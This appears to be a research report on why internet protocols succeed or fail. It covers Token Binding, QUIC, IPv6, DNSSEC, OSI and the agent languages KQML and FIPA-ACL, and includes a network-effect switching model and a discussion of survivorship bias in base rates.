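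Firefox and Safari had never supported Token Binding, so only Edge was left to support it. Microsoft was about to rebuild Edge on Chromium, which was dropping the feature. text/plain's *Protecting Auth Tokens* (2023), a blog post by Edge's former product manager for networking, explains that Microsoft later restored support in Edge, but only for sites that a company's administrator had listed. According to Microsoft, this worked on Windows in Edge versions 83 to 129. Support ended with version 130 in 2024, and no major browser has supported Token Binding since.

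#### Why the browsers dropped it

Harper weighed Token Binding's security benefit against the engineering and maintenance work, the risk of breaking websites, and low adoption. Less than 0.01% of HTTPS requests in the stable version of Chrome attempted to use it. That is weak evidence of low demand, since it mostly reflects how few people had changed an obscure setting.

Supporters of removing Token Binding raised more substantial objections on Chromium's mailing list. They argued that websites had better defences against malicious scripts, and that browser extensions and developer tools relied on being able to copy cookies. Opponents replied that Token Binding was valuable for proving that a request came from the right client, and that WebAuthn, a new web login standard, depended on it.

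The blog post describes further problems. Chromium stored the secret key in an ordinary file beside the cookies, so malicious software could steal both. Keeping the key in a security chip would have been safer, but on some computers this could delay a page by dozens of seconds. Many web servers did not support Token Binding. It also failed with proxies that inspect encrypted traffic, and these proxies are most common in the highly regulated companies that most wanted the protocol.

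Huitema reports that some implementers of the TLS extension lost interest, perhaps partly because of delays. The extension took more than three years to become an RFC, and its authors had to find a working group and then help create a new one. But most of Google's stated reasons would still have applied if the standard had been finished sooner, so the delay was probably not decisive.

Huitema's rating of medium deployment for Token Binding has not held up, at least in browsers. Thaler and Aboba count a protocol as undeployed if devices support it but leave it disabled, and Chrome left Token Binding disabled the whole time it supported it.

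### QUIC: one company at both ends

QUIC replaces TCP, the protocol that has traditionally delivered web data reliably and in order. HTTP/3 is the version of HTTP that runs over QUIC. Google developed QUIC in about 2012 and included it in Chromium in August 2013. *A Look at QUIC Use* (Huston, 2022) notes that the IETF published the QUIC standard as an RFC in May 2021, after almost eight years of public use.

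Google could start alone because it controlled both a browser and the servers that browser often contacted. QUIC's design also reduced the number of other parties who had to act. Huston (2025), in *A QUIC Progress Report*, describes two obstacles that a new transport protocol normally faces:

- Firewalls and similar devices often drop traffic they do not recognise. QUIC therefore travels inside UDP, an older protocol that most of them let through.
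- Transport software is usually part of the operating system, which many people are slow to update. QUIC can be part of the browser itself, so a browser update is enough.

#### How widely people use it

Estimates of QUIC's current use range from 17% to 70%, mainly because they measure different things:

- **Websites:** 39.5% supported HTTP/3 in May 2026, according to W3Techs' *Usage statistics of HTTP/3 for websites*.
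- **Requests:** Cloudflare's share for 2025 was 21%, including requests from automated programs, which often use older versions of HTTP.
- **Page loads:** Mansfeld and Inden (2026), in *A Browser’s Perspective*, report about 17% for Firefox on desktop computers. This counts only the main document of each page. They put the share of all individual requests nearer 30%.
- **Users:** Huston found that about 70% used QUIC when they fetched an item repeatedly from a test server that supported it. Only 15% to 20% used it on the first fetch.

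The table shows the results from one day of Huston's tests. The last figure is highest because the test server always offered QUIC, whereas many real websites do not. The gap between first and later fetches comes mostly from Chrome, which waits for a server to announce support during an ordinary connection. Safari looks for the announcement in the DNS before it connects.

| Browser | Tests | QUIC on first fetch | QUIC on later fetches only | No QUIC |
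|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 9,258,909 | 1.0% | 87.9% | 11.0% |
| Safari | 5,085,639 | 54.3% | 0.4% | 45.3% |
| Edge | 67,009 | 25.0% | 56.6% | 18.8% |
| Firefox | 12,989 | 36.8% | 44.6% | 18.6% |

In Macao, 86% of Safari tests failed to use QUIC, compared with 9% of Chrome tests. The gap was similar among customers of the same Internet provider, so the networks do not seem to be the cause of Safari's high failure rate.

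One browser maker can therefore change the total considerably. Across all browsers that day, about 77% of tests used QUIC. If Safari had failed only as often as Chrome, the figure would have been 89%. If Firefox had dropped QUIC completely, the figure would have fallen by less than 0.1 percentage points (own calculations). Huston's sample contains unusually few Firefox users, but even if Firefox's share were 3.7%, as it is for requests to Cloudflare, the loss would be at most about 4 points.

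Central control matters on the server side too. W3Techs' *Usage of HTTP/3 as site element broken down by web servers* (2026) found HTTP/3 on 87.3% of sites served by Cloudflare, 13.5% of those served by Nginx and 2.4% of those served by Apache. Cloudflare can change a setting centrally for its customers, while support on Nginx and Apache sites depends on thousands of separate decisions by the organisations that install and configure the software.

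### A few powerful implementers or many small ones?

The case for a few powerful implementers is that they can get working software into use very quickly. Apple added quantum-resistant encryption to iOS 26 in September 2025. Within four days, the share of requests from iOS devices that supported it rose from just under 2% to 11%, according to Cloudflare. By early December, more than a quarter used it. Small projects, however many, could not have reached so many people in that time. Thaler and Aboba's advice is consistent with this. They suggest asking whether implementers are ready to build a protocol "in ways that are likely to be deployed", and they set no minimum number of implementers.

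Powerful implementers still need support at the other end of the connection. Mansfeld and Inden found that only about 1% of Firefox connections used Encrypted Client Hello, which hides the name of the website a person is visiting. Its use is limited because only about 16% of the relevant DNS records contain the settings it needs. Similarly, Cloudflare enabled IPv6 by default for all its customers in 2014, but users' networks must support it too. In 2025, only 29% of requests that could have used IPv6 did so.

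One argument for having many implementers is that independent teams are more likely to find ambiguities in a specification, as the IETF's old two-implementation rule assumed. Many implementers can also spread a protocol to places that no single company controls. According to Thaler and Aboba, the free Berkeley code led many others to adopt IPv4. OSI had powerful governments as customers, but they could not make up for its lack of good software.

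Broad support also protects a protocol if one backer loses interest. Token Binding depended on two browser makers, and Google's withdrawal left Microsoft to maintain it largely alone. QUIC is much less exposed to this risk, but its growth has been slow outside the companies that promoted it. W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of site elements for websites* (2026) reports that 34.3% of sites used HTTP/3, which runs over QUIC, in April 2025 and 39.1% did a year later. HTTP/3's share of requests to Cloudflare barely changed in 2025.

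For protocols that connect browsers to websites, a few powerful implementers probably matter more at the start, while a wider group matters more for reaching the remaining users and for keeping the protocol in use if an implementer withdraws. This judgement is based on a handful of prominent cases with known outcomes, so we cannot estimate from it how much either kind of support raises the odds of adoption. To test it, we would need a sample of RFCs and, for each one, the number of separate implementations at publication, the organisations behind them, and the share of users who already had the protocol switched on. That share may be the most useful of the three for a forecaster to check, since Google and Microsoft both helped to write Token Binding, yet most of their users never had it switched on.

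## What happens when a new protocol faces an incumbent?

A powerful implementer can put a new protocol on millions of devices, but the people at the other end may already have one that works. In the labelled sample, new protocols that faced an incumbent did worse than those that didn't, though this may be due to chance. Theory also suggests that incumbents are hard to replace, because a communication protocol is worth more to each user when more people use it, and the incumbent starts with all the users.

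### A simple model of switching

Suppose that everyone uses either an old protocol or a new one, and let x be the share using the new one. Three other quantities affect the choice:

- **a** is the strength of the network effect, meaning the value to a user of being able to reach everyone rather than no one.
- **g** is the quality of gateways between the two protocols, from 0 (no gateways) to 1 (as good as a direct connection).
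- **d** is the private gain from switching, net of its cost. It is negative if switching costs more than it brings.

Someone on the new protocol reaches a share x of users directly and the other 1 − x through gateways, which is worth a[x + g(1 − x)]. Someone on the old protocol gets a[(1 − x) + gx]. Subtracting the second from the first and adding d gives the condition for switching:

a(1 − g)(2x − 1) + d > 0

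The first term is negative while fewer than half of users have switched, so the network effect at first favours the incumbent. Setting the left side to zero gives the tipping point, above which the new protocol spreads by itself:

x* = 1/2 − d / [2a(1 − g)]

With a = 8, d = 1 and no gateways, the tipping point x* is 1/2 − 1/16, or about 44%. Below that share, even people who have already switched would gain by going back. The table shows how gateways change the tipping point for a protocol with a private gain and for one with an equal private loss (own calculations with invented values).

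| Gateway quality (g) | Share needed if d = 1 | Share needed if d = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44% | 56% |
| 0.5 | 38% | 63% |
| 0.75 | 25% | 75% |
| Above 0.875 | None | Cannot spread from any share |

If switching brings a private gain, better gateways help the new protocol, because early adopters can still reach everyone else. Once g exceeds 1 − d/a, which is 0.875 here, the new protocol needs no initial users.

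If d is negative, better gateways protect the incumbent, because people would switch only to join a majority, and good gateways let them reach that majority without switching. If gateway quality is above 0.875, even a new protocol that everyone already used would lose its users to the old one.

### What fuller models add

The formula is a special case of a model in *The Curse of Incompatible (Network) Technologies and the Role of Gateways* (Guérin et al., 2010). In that model, users can differ in how much they value quality and can choose neither technology, and gateways can work better in one direction than the other.

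They applied the model to IPv6, assuming it would be cheaper for users than IPv4 and about as good. In the model, IPv6 never took off against a well-established IPv4 without gateways. With gateways above about 70% efficiency, it eventually took over no matter how many people used IPv4 at the start. In the simple formula, a 70% threshold corresponds to a private gain of 0.3a, or 30% of the full network effect (own calculation).

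The fuller model also has less intuitive outcomes. In one example, better gateways cut the share of people using either technology from 100% to below 20%. In others, adoption cycles indefinitely. This happens only if users of the old technology benefit more from reaching users of the new one than from reaching each other. That could be true of video calling, if people with low-definition equipment can receive high-definition pictures.

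The earlier *Modeling the adoption of new network architectures* (Joseph, Shetty and colleagues, 2007) likewise found that more efficient converters usually speed up adoption but sometimes hinder it. Its model treated users as identical, so only one technology survived. *Dynamics of Competition Between Incumbent and Emerging Network Technologies* (Jin, Sen and colleagues, 2008) let users differ and found that both technologies could survive, even without gateways.

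The simple formula shows why if d varies between users. Suppose it is spread evenly from −9 to 11, so that the average is still 1, and a is again 8. The share of people who prefer the new protocol is then:

[11 + 8(1 − g)(2x − 1)] / 20

Adoption settles where this share equals x, which is at 75% without gateways, 58% with g = 0.5 and 55% with perfect gateways (own calculations). Even though the average user gains from switching, better gateways reduce the new protocol's final share because reluctant users feel less pressure to follow the majority.

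Jin and colleagues also warn that steady early growth can be misleading. In their model, a new technology often fails if the incumbent is growing faster, so a forecaster should track the growth of both.

#### When users do not choose

Most people do not choose between IPv4 and IPv6. Their Internet provider chooses for them, and each website decides whether to support IPv6. Guerin and Hosanagar (2010), in *Fostering IPv6 Migration Through Network Quality Differentials*, modelled a provider that has run out of IPv4 addresses. It gives new customers only IPv6 and runs translators so that they can still reach IPv4 websites. If IPv6 is no better than IPv4 and existing customers stay on IPv4, the share of websites that add IPv6 is:

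u(q − t) / c, up to a maximum of 1

Here u is the number of IPv6-only users relative to existing IPv4 users, q is the quality of a direct IPv6 connection, and t is the quality of a translated one. An IPv4 connection has quality 1. The cost of adding IPv6 varies between websites, and c is the highest cost, as a share of the website's original revenue.

In their example, q is 0.8 and c is 0.1. If translation quality is 0.74, all websites have added IPv6 once there are 1.67 IPv6-only users for every existing IPv4 user. Improving translation to 0.79 raises the number needed to 10 (own calculation). Providers therefore face a dilemma, since new customers will not accept IPv6 without good translation, but good translation gives websites little reason to add it.

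### How TCP/IP defeated OSI

In the 1980s, governments expected the OSI protocols to replace TCP/IP, the protocols at the core of the Internet. From August 1990, US federal agencies had to ask for OSI when they bought new networks. The government dropped the requirement in 1995, when TCP/IP had already clearly won.

OSI probably had a small x in the model, because TCP/IP already connected many universities and research centres, and a negative d, because OSI's software was incomplete. Since the network effect and the incomplete software both worked against OSI, we can't tell from its defeat which mattered more.

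Gateways may have helped TCP/IP too. A 1987 RFC specified how to run OSI applications over TCP/IP networks, partly to ease the expected move to OSI. But it also let people use OSI applications without replacing their TCP/IP networks. Some parts of OSI survived this way. LDAP, a widely used protocol for looking up people and accounts, began as a simpler way to access OSI's directory service, and secure websites still use a certificate format from the same directory standards.

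Asynchronous Transfer Mode (ATM), another protocol with official support, also failed to displace TCP/IP. European telephone companies wanted each unit of data to carry 32 bytes, which suited voice calls, while North American companies wanted 64. The committee settled on 48, according to APNIC.

TCP/IP has also replaced incumbents. One example in Guérin's 2010 slides is SNA, IBM's older networking system. Jin and colleagues add that such replacements took a long time.

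### IPv6: thirty years to reach half of users

IPv4 has about 4.3 billion possible addresses, too few for every person and device. IPv6 solved this with much longer addresses, but a device with only IPv6 cannot communicate directly with one that has only IPv4. Guerin and Hosanagar call this incompatibility "probably the single biggest mistake" in the design of IPv6.

The first IPv6 specification was published in December 1995, and a transition plan followed within a year. *Planning for Protocol Adoption and Subsequent Transitions* (Thaler, 2017; RFC 8170), an IAB document, describes the plan, in which computers would run both protocols until all of them had IPv6, and IPv4 could then be quietly retired.

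Running both protocols is like having a perfect gateway, because adopters can still reach the old network. The decision to adopt therefore depended almost entirely on d, which was negative for most Internet providers and websites. They would pay for equipment and training but gain no new users, because everyone already had IPv4.

The parties also waited for one another. Guérin explains that providers saw few IPv6 websites, websites saw few IPv6 users, and equipment makers saw little demand from either. In 2009 only 515 networks used IPv6, while about 23,000 used IPv4. Barely 40% of the websites that offered IPv6 performed as well over it as over IPv4, though that share rose to 80% by 2013.

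IPv4 lasted longer than expected because NAT let many devices share an address and companies began to sell addresses they did not need. ARIN's *Economic Factors Affecting IPv6 Deployment* (2019) argues that the move to IPv6 is a competition between standards rather than a migration. Thaler adds that some advocates led some people to doubt IPv6 itself by exaggerating its security benefits and predicting that IPv4 addresses would run out years earlier than they did.

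#### What changed when addresses ran out

The central pool of unassigned IPv4 addresses ran out in February 2011, and the regional pools began to follow. A growing network that stayed with IPv4 now had to buy addresses or share them more heavily, so d rose and could become positive. Networks that already had enough addresses had much less reason to change. APNIC's *Google hits 50% IPv6* (2026) cites the Indian mobile operator Reliance Jio as a prominent example of a newer company for which IPv6 made economic sense.

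Sources differ on how quickly the shortage led to growth. Guérin says deployment accelerated from 2011, whereas Thaler says it rose significantly only a few years after various regions had run out. Governments also tried measures such as tax incentives in South Korea and mandates for private companies in Belgium and Singapore, but Thaler finds that few were valuable enough to drive much deployment.

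*Quantifying Deployability & Evolvability of Future Internet Architectures via Economic Models* (2018) instead attributes the difficulty of deploying a new Internet architecture to the need for many providers to act together. This need for coordination probably explains some of the delay, but shortage seems to have mattered more in getting individual providers to act.

#### How many people use IPv6 now

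Google reported that 50.10% of its users connected over IPv6 on 28 March 2026, the first time the share had passed half. Growth had slowed, according to *18 Years Later, IPv6 Reaches Majority* (Ford, 2026). The share had peaked at 49.56% on 21 June 2025 and took nine months to rise another half a percentage point.

APNIC's figure for 23 April 2026 was lower, at 42%. APNIC tests users through online advertisements, calculates a rate for each economy, and weights each rate by the economy's estimated number of Internet users. Google counts the people who use its own services. Their figures for individual economies generally agree, so most of the difference probably comes from the weighting. Ford gives an average of 43% across several sources.

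These figures count people rather than data. APNIC's 42% is the share of people who can use IPv6, and APNIC separately tests whether they do so when IPv4 is also available (*How we measure*, 2025). Bush (2026), in *More than half of google traffic is now ipv6*, pointed out that IPv6 carried only about 10% of traffic at one large exchange point in Seattle, where networks pass traffic to each other. That 10% may understate IPv6's share of all data, because large video and content companies often store copies of their content inside providers' networks, and traffic from those copies never crosses an exchange.

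Adoption is 73% in France and 72% in India, but 10% in Spain and 4% in Egypt. These differences fit a model in which d varies between providers and both protocols coexist. They do not show where adoption will settle, because d can keep changing as addresses become scarcer or cheaper.

### Did IPv6 refute the 1.5% estimate?

*A Statistical Exploration of Protocol Adoption* applied its regression model to IPv6 and gave it a 1.5% chance of success. IPv6 added little value for other protocols, and it had three further handicaps:

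- It was incompatible with its predecessor.
- It needed adoption across the whole Internet.
- It required changes to other protocols.

The researchers then changed these features in the model, ignoring whether the changes were technically possible. Removing the need to change other protocols helped most, although Guérin thinks longer addresses probably made this infeasible. With all three handicaps removed, the estimated chance was 75%.

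The odds of success are about 0.015 with all three handicaps and 3 without them, a roughly 200-fold difference (own calculation). That is a very large effect to estimate from roughly 70 RFCs on Internet and transport protocols, few of which can have had all three handicaps. The true probability of success with all three could have been several times higher than the estimate, and the difference would be undetectable in a sample this small.

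The sample's 61% success rate is a smaller problem, because the estimate for IPv6 would be low at either of the bounds calculated earlier for all RFCs. It would be about 0.5% if the true rate were 34% and about 3% if it were 78% (own calculation).

Whether IPv6 then defied the forecast depends on the definition of success and the deadline, as the table shows.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Was IPv6 in wide use ten years after its specification, in December 2005? | No |
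| Had half of Google's users connected over it by the end of 2025? | No |
| Had they done so by the end of March 2026? | Yes, on at least one day |
| Could half of all Internet users use it in April 2026, by APNIC's measure? | No, 42% could |
| Has it replaced IPv4? | No |

The model's predictions had no deadline, because it learned from expert judgements of RFCs of different ages. Its 1.5% is best read as the chance that a protocol like IPv6 would have looked successful when the experts judged it. The prediction holds up reasonably well on that reading, since Guérin still described IPv6 as "not mainstream" in 2018.

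Later growth in IPv6 use is evidence against a 1.5% chance that it would ever be widely used. Suppose another model had put that chance at 30%. If IPv6 is now a success, that outcome was 20 times as likely under the second model (own calculation). A single case cannot show that either probability was right, but such a success should make a forecaster doubt the 1.5% figure.

The model also held a protocol's features fixed. IPv6's design hardly changed between 2005 and 2026, but the cost of not adopting it changed. Anyone forecasting the adoption of a protocol that faces an incumbent should therefore give a date and consider what might make the incumbent more expensive or less useful before then.

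### DNSSEC: compatible but still little used

DNSSEC adds digital signatures to DNS answers so that forged answers can be detected. Two separate groups have to adopt it. Domain owners must sign their records, and the operators of resolvers, the servers that look up addresses for users, must check the signatures.

DNSSEC adoption is much higher among resolvers than among domains. APNIC's *Towards an industry best practice for DNSSEC automation* (2026) reports a validation rate of 36% in 2025, but a secure delegation rate of 7%. Validation means that a user's resolver checks signatures. Secure delegation means that the parent domain, such as .com, holds a record used to verify the signed domain's key.

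DNSSEC can detect a forged answer only if the domain is signed and the resolver validates signatures. If every domain were equally popular and the two rates were independent, DNSSEC would protect 0.36 × 0.07, or about 2.5%, of lookups. The share is probably higher for popular websites. *Towards an Industry Best Practice for DS Automation* (Jantzen and Thomassen, 2025) puts secure delegation at 18% among the top 1,000 domains, which would raise the protected share to 6.5% (own calculations).

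Unlike IPv6, DNSSEC is compatible with its predecessor. Older resolvers can still look up signed domains, and newer resolvers still accept unsigned ones. In the model, this makes g close to 1, so the large number of unsigned domains is not much of an obstacle to adoption. The low adoption rate suggests that d is negative for many domain owners.

The likely reason is upkeep. Owners must replace keys periodically, and replacing the main one means coordinating with the operator of the parent domain. A mistake can make a website unreachable for everyone whose resolver checks signatures. Resolver operators have an easier task, and one operator's decision covers all its users.

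CircleID's *DNSSEC Doesn't Need a Better Story* (2026) argues for this explanation using a survey of 905 domains. In the survey, 33.8% of government domains used DNSSEC, compared with 20.4% of the largest cloud companies' domains and 2.9% of sports brands' domains. Technical skill alone therefore does not explain adoption. But the survey covered prominent organisations rather than a random sample, so its figures are more fairly compared with the 18% rate for leading domains than with the 7% rate for all domains. It also did not measure upkeep costs, so it supports the explanation only indirectly.

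Automation could reduce that work. Several national registries, including those for .ch, .cz and .se, already let a domain's DNS operator update its DS record automatically. Sheng and Thomassen's *Operational Recommendations for DNSSEC Delegation Signer (DS) Automation* sets out recommended practice. Registries for generic domains such as .com, which has 159.4 million names, need approval from ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the domain name system, to do the same. If automation makes d positive, adoption could grow without first reaching a tipping point.

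### What a transition plan can change

A planner can try to raise d, improve gateways or get many users to switch together. The most direct way to do the last is a "flag day", when everyone replaces the old protocol at once. This worked for IPv4 when the network was small, but Thaler considers it impractical or even impossible when many organisations must act. The alternative is to run both protocols for a time, which adds costs and may let the old one spread further.

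Smaller coordinated events can still help. On World IPv6 Day, competing companies turned on IPv6 together, so none had to fear losing customers to the others if something broke. They planned to turn it off afterwards, but some found no problems and left it on. For a later event, World IPv6 Launch, the organizers asked websites to enable IPv6 permanently and large providers to enable it for at least 1% of their users.

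Thaler recommends that a transition plan first describe how people actually use the old protocol, then explain what each party would gain from changing. The plan should also define phases, measures of progress and a fallback, and include a way to reach people who do not follow the IETF. Planners are especially prone to wishful thinking when they analyze incentives, as the early claims for IPv6 illustrate.

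How well a gateway works depends partly on the protocol's design. Software can often translate between formats without loss, but it can almost never do so when the protocols differ in meaning, although AI agents may be able to handle some of those differences. HTTP/2 completely changed the format of web messages but kept their meaning, and its designers did not aim to retire HTTP/1.1. When the old protocol can stay in use indefinitely, a forecaster should not require it to disappear before counting the new one as a success.

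Changing a default can also revive a failed transition. Explicit Congestion Notification (ECN) lets routers signal that a network is becoming overloaded before they drop data. Early attempts to use it in the 2000s crashed some home routers, and firewalls began to block it. Linux and Windows servers then adopted a default that carried almost no risk. They accepted ECN if a user's device requested it but did not request it themselves. Support among the million most popular web servers rose from near zero in 2008 to 65% in late 2014. Most users' devices still did not request ECN by default, so the 65% measures readiness rather than use.

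## How do protocols that start outside the IETF fare?

The success rates measured so far cover documents that went through the IETF, but companies, researchers and individuals also launch protocols outside it. Counts of IETF documents leave out the protocols among these that fail and include the successful ones late, if at all. For example, robots.txt is a file listing the pages that a website's owner does not want crawlers (programs that collect pages for search engines) to visit. Martijn Koster proposed it in 1994, and the main crawlers of the time soon followed it. Koster's 1996 Internet-Draft expired, and the IETF did not publish an RFC until 2022. A count of drafts would have classified robots.txt as a failure for about 25 years, even though it was one of the web's most widely used conventions.

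The IETF's database includes abandoned drafts, but there appears to be no similar register of protocols launched by companies or consortia. So nobody has measured how often a protocol comes into wide use without becoming an RFC. Thaler and Aboba describe successes that started outside the IETF, such as HTTP and SSH, but they did not count the failures.

### Eight cases

Without a count, the best substitute is a set of cases chosen by a stated rule. The eight protocols below all began outside the IETF and were public by the end of 2009, so each has had well over the 5 to 10 years that Thaler and Aboba advise waiting. They were chosen to include both well-known successes and failures with strong backing, so the share that succeeded can't be used as a base rate.

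| Protocol | Launch and main backers | Time to wide use | Standards body | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KQML, a language for software agents | About 1990; researchers in a programme begun by DARPA, the US military's research agency | Not reached outside the agent field | None | Used mainly in research |
| robots.txt | 1994; Martijn Koster | About two years | IETF, 2022 | Success |
| FIPA-ACL, another agent language | 1997; mostly telecom and electronics companies | Not reached outside the agent field | FIPA, which joined the IEEE in 2005 | Little use on the open web |
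| SOAP, for calling programs over a network | 1999; Microsoft, later joined by IBM and others | A few years, mainly inside companies | W3C, 2003 | Mixed |
| UDDI, a directory of such programs | 2000; Ariba, IBM and Microsoft | Not reached | OASIS | Public directory closed in 2006 |
| CUBIC | 2005; university researchers | About a year, through Linux | IETF, 2018 | Success |
| Google Wave's federation protocol, for sharing live documents between servers | 2009; Google | Not reached | None | Project retired in 2018 |
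| SPDY, a faster way to carry web pages | 2009; Google | About three years | IETF, as HTTP/2, 2015 | Success through its successor |

In the three successes, a few parties could start without waiting for everyone else. CUBIC needs a change only on the sending computer, and Thaler and Aboba cite methods of this kind as mechanisms that one party can adopt alone. A website owner can add a robots.txt file in minutes, and in 1994 there were few crawlers to persuade. Google controlled both a browser and popular websites, so it could use SPDY between them, as it later did with QUIC. Browsers could fall back to ordinary HTTP when a site did not support SPDY.

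UDDI and Wave had powerful backers but gave other organisations little reason to join. UDDI's backers expected companies to list their services in a public directory, where other companies' software would find them automatically. Businesses usually choose suppliers through people and contracts, so they probably had little use for the directory. Wave's federation protocol let organisations run their own servers and connect them to Google's Wave service, but that service attracted too few users to make connecting worthwhile.

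SOAP is harder to classify because its success depends on whether it was meant for business software or for the whole web. Many companies and governments built internal systems on it, and some still run them. But new public web services mostly moved to simpler messages over plain HTTP, and many of the specifications that extended SOAP were much less widely used.

### What KQML specified

KQML and FIPA-ACL are the closest precedents for today's AI agent protocols, since both were meant to let independently written agents work together. *The current landscape of Agent Communication Languages* (Labrou, Finin and Peng, 1999) traces KQML, the Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language, to DARPA's Knowledge Sharing Effort. Dozens of university and industry researchers took part. They wanted a common language so that programs with different internal designs could share knowledge.

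A KQML message has three layers:

- **Content:** the statement or question itself, in whatever language the two agents share.
- **Message:** the type of message, such as a question or an assertion, with the names of the content's language and vocabulary.
- **Communication:** the sender, the receiver and an identifier that links a reply to its question.

In one KQML example, an agent asks a server for the price of an IBM share. Its message has the type "ask-one" and names an ontology, a defined vocabulary in which terms such as "price" have an agreed meaning. The server's reply has the type "tell" and contains the price and the identifier from the agent's message. KQML software can deliver both messages without understanding their content. Agents called facilitators keep registries, forward messages and match requests with agents that can answer them.

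Under KQML, an agent could support just one or two message types, and any group could add its own. No organisation had the authority to settle a single version, and for the first few years the message types had only informal definitions. After eight years of use, different implementations generally could not work together. Labrou and colleagues attribute this mainly to research groups gaining nothing by making their agents compatible with anyone else's. Each project wrote its own software for naming agents, registering them and finding services.

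### FIPA's attempt at a standard

The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA) set out to provide the formal standards that KQML lacked. *A guided tour to FIPA* (Chiariglione, 1997) dates the idea to December 1995. Representatives of five companies signed the founding papers in Geneva in September 1996, and the first directors came from BT, IBM and the Italian telecom laboratory CSELT. Other early participants included Alcatel, NEC, NTT and Siemens. FIPA eventually had more than 60 members from over 20 countries.

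Full members paid 3,500 Swiss francs a year (about $2,500), less than a tenth of the $27,000 entrance fee that Thaler and Aboba report for the failed phone protocol WAP. Cost therefore probably did not keep large companies away.

FIPA wrote its specifications before it had users. It selected four applications (personal assistants, travel planning, broadcasting and network management), invited proposals for the technology they needed, and planned to finish its first specifications by the end of 1997. In the spring of 1998, Labrou and colleagues knew of no published, deployed system that claimed to use FIPA's Agent Communication Language (FIPA-ACL). All the systems they described used some version of KQML.

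FIPA-ACL borrowed KQML's syntax but gave each message type a precise meaning, based on the sender's beliefs and intentions. For example, agent *i* may inform agent *j* that a statement φ is true only if:

Bᵢφ ∧ ¬Bᵢ(Bifⱼφ ∨ Uifⱼφ)

The first part means that *i* believes φ. The second means that *i* does not think *j* already has a view, firm or uncertain, on whether φ is true. The intended effect is that *j* comes to believe φ (Bⱼφ), although *j* is free not to.

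FIPA also defined about 20 message types and a set of standard conversations, including auctions and the "contract net", in which one agent invites bids for a task and chooses among them. It specified a directory for finding agents, a service for managing them and a way to transport messages (Poslad, 2007, *Specifying Protocols for Multi-Agent Systems Interaction*).

Poslad also collects the main criticisms of the formal definitions. Nobody can look inside another company's agent to check what it believes, so it is very hard to test whether an agent follows the rules. The definitions assume that agents are sincere, which is unrealistic in commerce. The definitions also exclude some ordinary messages. For example, an agent that repeats an agreed price to confirm a deal breaks the rule above, because it knows the other agent already knows the price.

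### How widely people used them

Within the agent field, both languages did well. *Augmenting Agent Platforms to Facilitate Conversation Reasoning* (2015) describes both as widely adopted and says many agent toolkits support one or the other. Boeing used KQML in a framework for building agents, and other projects used it for manufacturing planning. Poslad's 2003 Internet survey found 80 projects that reported using FIPA's specifications, and developers built 10 to 20 toolkits for them. Agentcities, a European project (2001 to 2003), built a shared test network that nearly 150 agent systems joined.

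FIPA's specifications also allowed separate implementations to work together, which the IETF has long valued. In 1999 and 2001, developers tested three toolkits, JADE, FIPA-OS and ZEUS, and found that their core functions interoperated after minor changes. But Petrova, Puzikov and colleagues (2025) report in *From Multi-Agent Systems and the Semantic Web to Agentic AI* that compliant agents in Agentcities needed further agreements outside the standard before they could cooperate. FIPA left vocabularies for specific tasks to each application, so two agents could exchange messages correctly and still lack shared terms for booking a hotel.

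FIPA's standards did not come into wide use outside the field. Poslad, who had helped to develop FIPA-OS, wrote in 2007 that widespread deployment of multi-agent systems still seemed some way off. Of the five open-source FIPA toolkits, only JADE was still active. A European roadmap from 2004 had predicted fully open, scalable agent systems from about 2009. *Industrial deployment of multi-agent technologies*, a review of industrial projects, found that companies were strongly involved but had not used the technology's full potential. Petrova and colleagues conclude that FIPA-based systems never gained widespread adoption on the open web.

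FIPA-ACL is a failure by Thaler and Aboba's definition. FIPA wanted agents to work together across a large number of applications, and 80 projects fall far short of that. The same record would count as a success if FIPA's goal had been a common language for agent researchers.

### Why they did not spread

Bulky message formats based on XML, a text format for structured data, are one of the weaker explanations, although *A survey of agent interoperability protocols* (2025) partly blames them. KQML used a compact syntax borrowed from the programming language Lisp, and Labrou and colleagues suggested XML as an improvement. FIPA supported XML but also offered plain text and a compact binary format for slow connections. The survey's other explanation for FIPA, the work of managing shared ontologies, is more plausible, given what happened in Agentcities.

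Critics also often fault the formal definitions. Amit Chopra, a researcher on multi-agent systems, called both languages' semantics "ill-conceived" in a 2025 message to a W3C mailing list. But poor semantics may not have mattered much. According to Poslad, most developers ignored the formal definitions and relied on agreed conversation patterns instead. *History, State of the Art and Challenges for Agent Communication Languages* calls semantics the least important concern for anyone building an agent system. Neither the loosely defined KQML nor the strictly defined FIPA-ACL spread far, which also suggests that semantics was not decisive.

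FIPA's poor fit with the web probably did more damage. Web servers mostly answer separate, simple requests, whereas FIPA agents hold conversations in which each message depends on earlier ones. Poslad notes that much of the web relies on two basic kinds of exchange, while FIPA has about 20 message types. FIPA's first transport method also worked badly through firewalls and on wireless networks, though FIPA later added HTTP. Petrova and colleagues say that gateways between FIPA agents and web services hid these differences without removing them.

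In 1999 Labrou and colleagues warned that agent languages were developing separately from mainstream Internet technology and that no major player had shown interest. FIPA did have large members, but most were telecom and electronics companies rather than makers of browsers or web servers. *Applications of Multi-Agent Systems*, a workshop report from the late 1990s, had warned that agent methods might have less than five years before other methods became de facto standards. Two competing methods, SOAP and UDDI, appeared within that time, although UDDI later failed.

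Lack of demand is the most convincing explanation. Labrou and colleagues observed at the time that research groups had no practical reason to make their agents compatible. In terms of the switching model, an early adopter gained little private benefit and had few others to communicate with. Petrova and colleagues go further and argue that the main obstacle was the agents, which could not reason well enough to support applications that people wanted. They make this argument with hindsight, and a historical survey cannot test it. If it is correct, a better-designed language would probably have failed too, and FIPA's history is weaker evidence about protocols for more capable agents.

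### Why remembered cases overstate success

Survivorship bias is the error of judging a group only by the members that lasted. Someone who looked on today's computers for protocols that started outside the IETF would find CUBIC, robots.txt and HTTP/2, but would probably miss UDDI, Wave, KQML and FIPA-ACL. They might then conclude that nearly all such protocols succeed.

The set of eight avoids this extreme but is still biased. People remember UDDI and Wave because famous companies launched them. A protocol that a small company published in 2003 and abandoned a year later is unlikely to appear in any history.

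A simple formula shows how large the effect can be. If people are *k* times as likely to remember a success as a failure, then:

true odds of success = remembered odds / k

If SOAP counts as a failure, the set has three successes and five failures, a success rate of 38%. As an illustration, if these eight were a random sample of remembered protocols, the true rate would be 23% for a *k* of 2, 11% for a *k* of 5, and 6% for a *k* of 10 (own calculations). Nobody knows the value of *k*, so even a large collection of remembered cases cannot provide a base rate.

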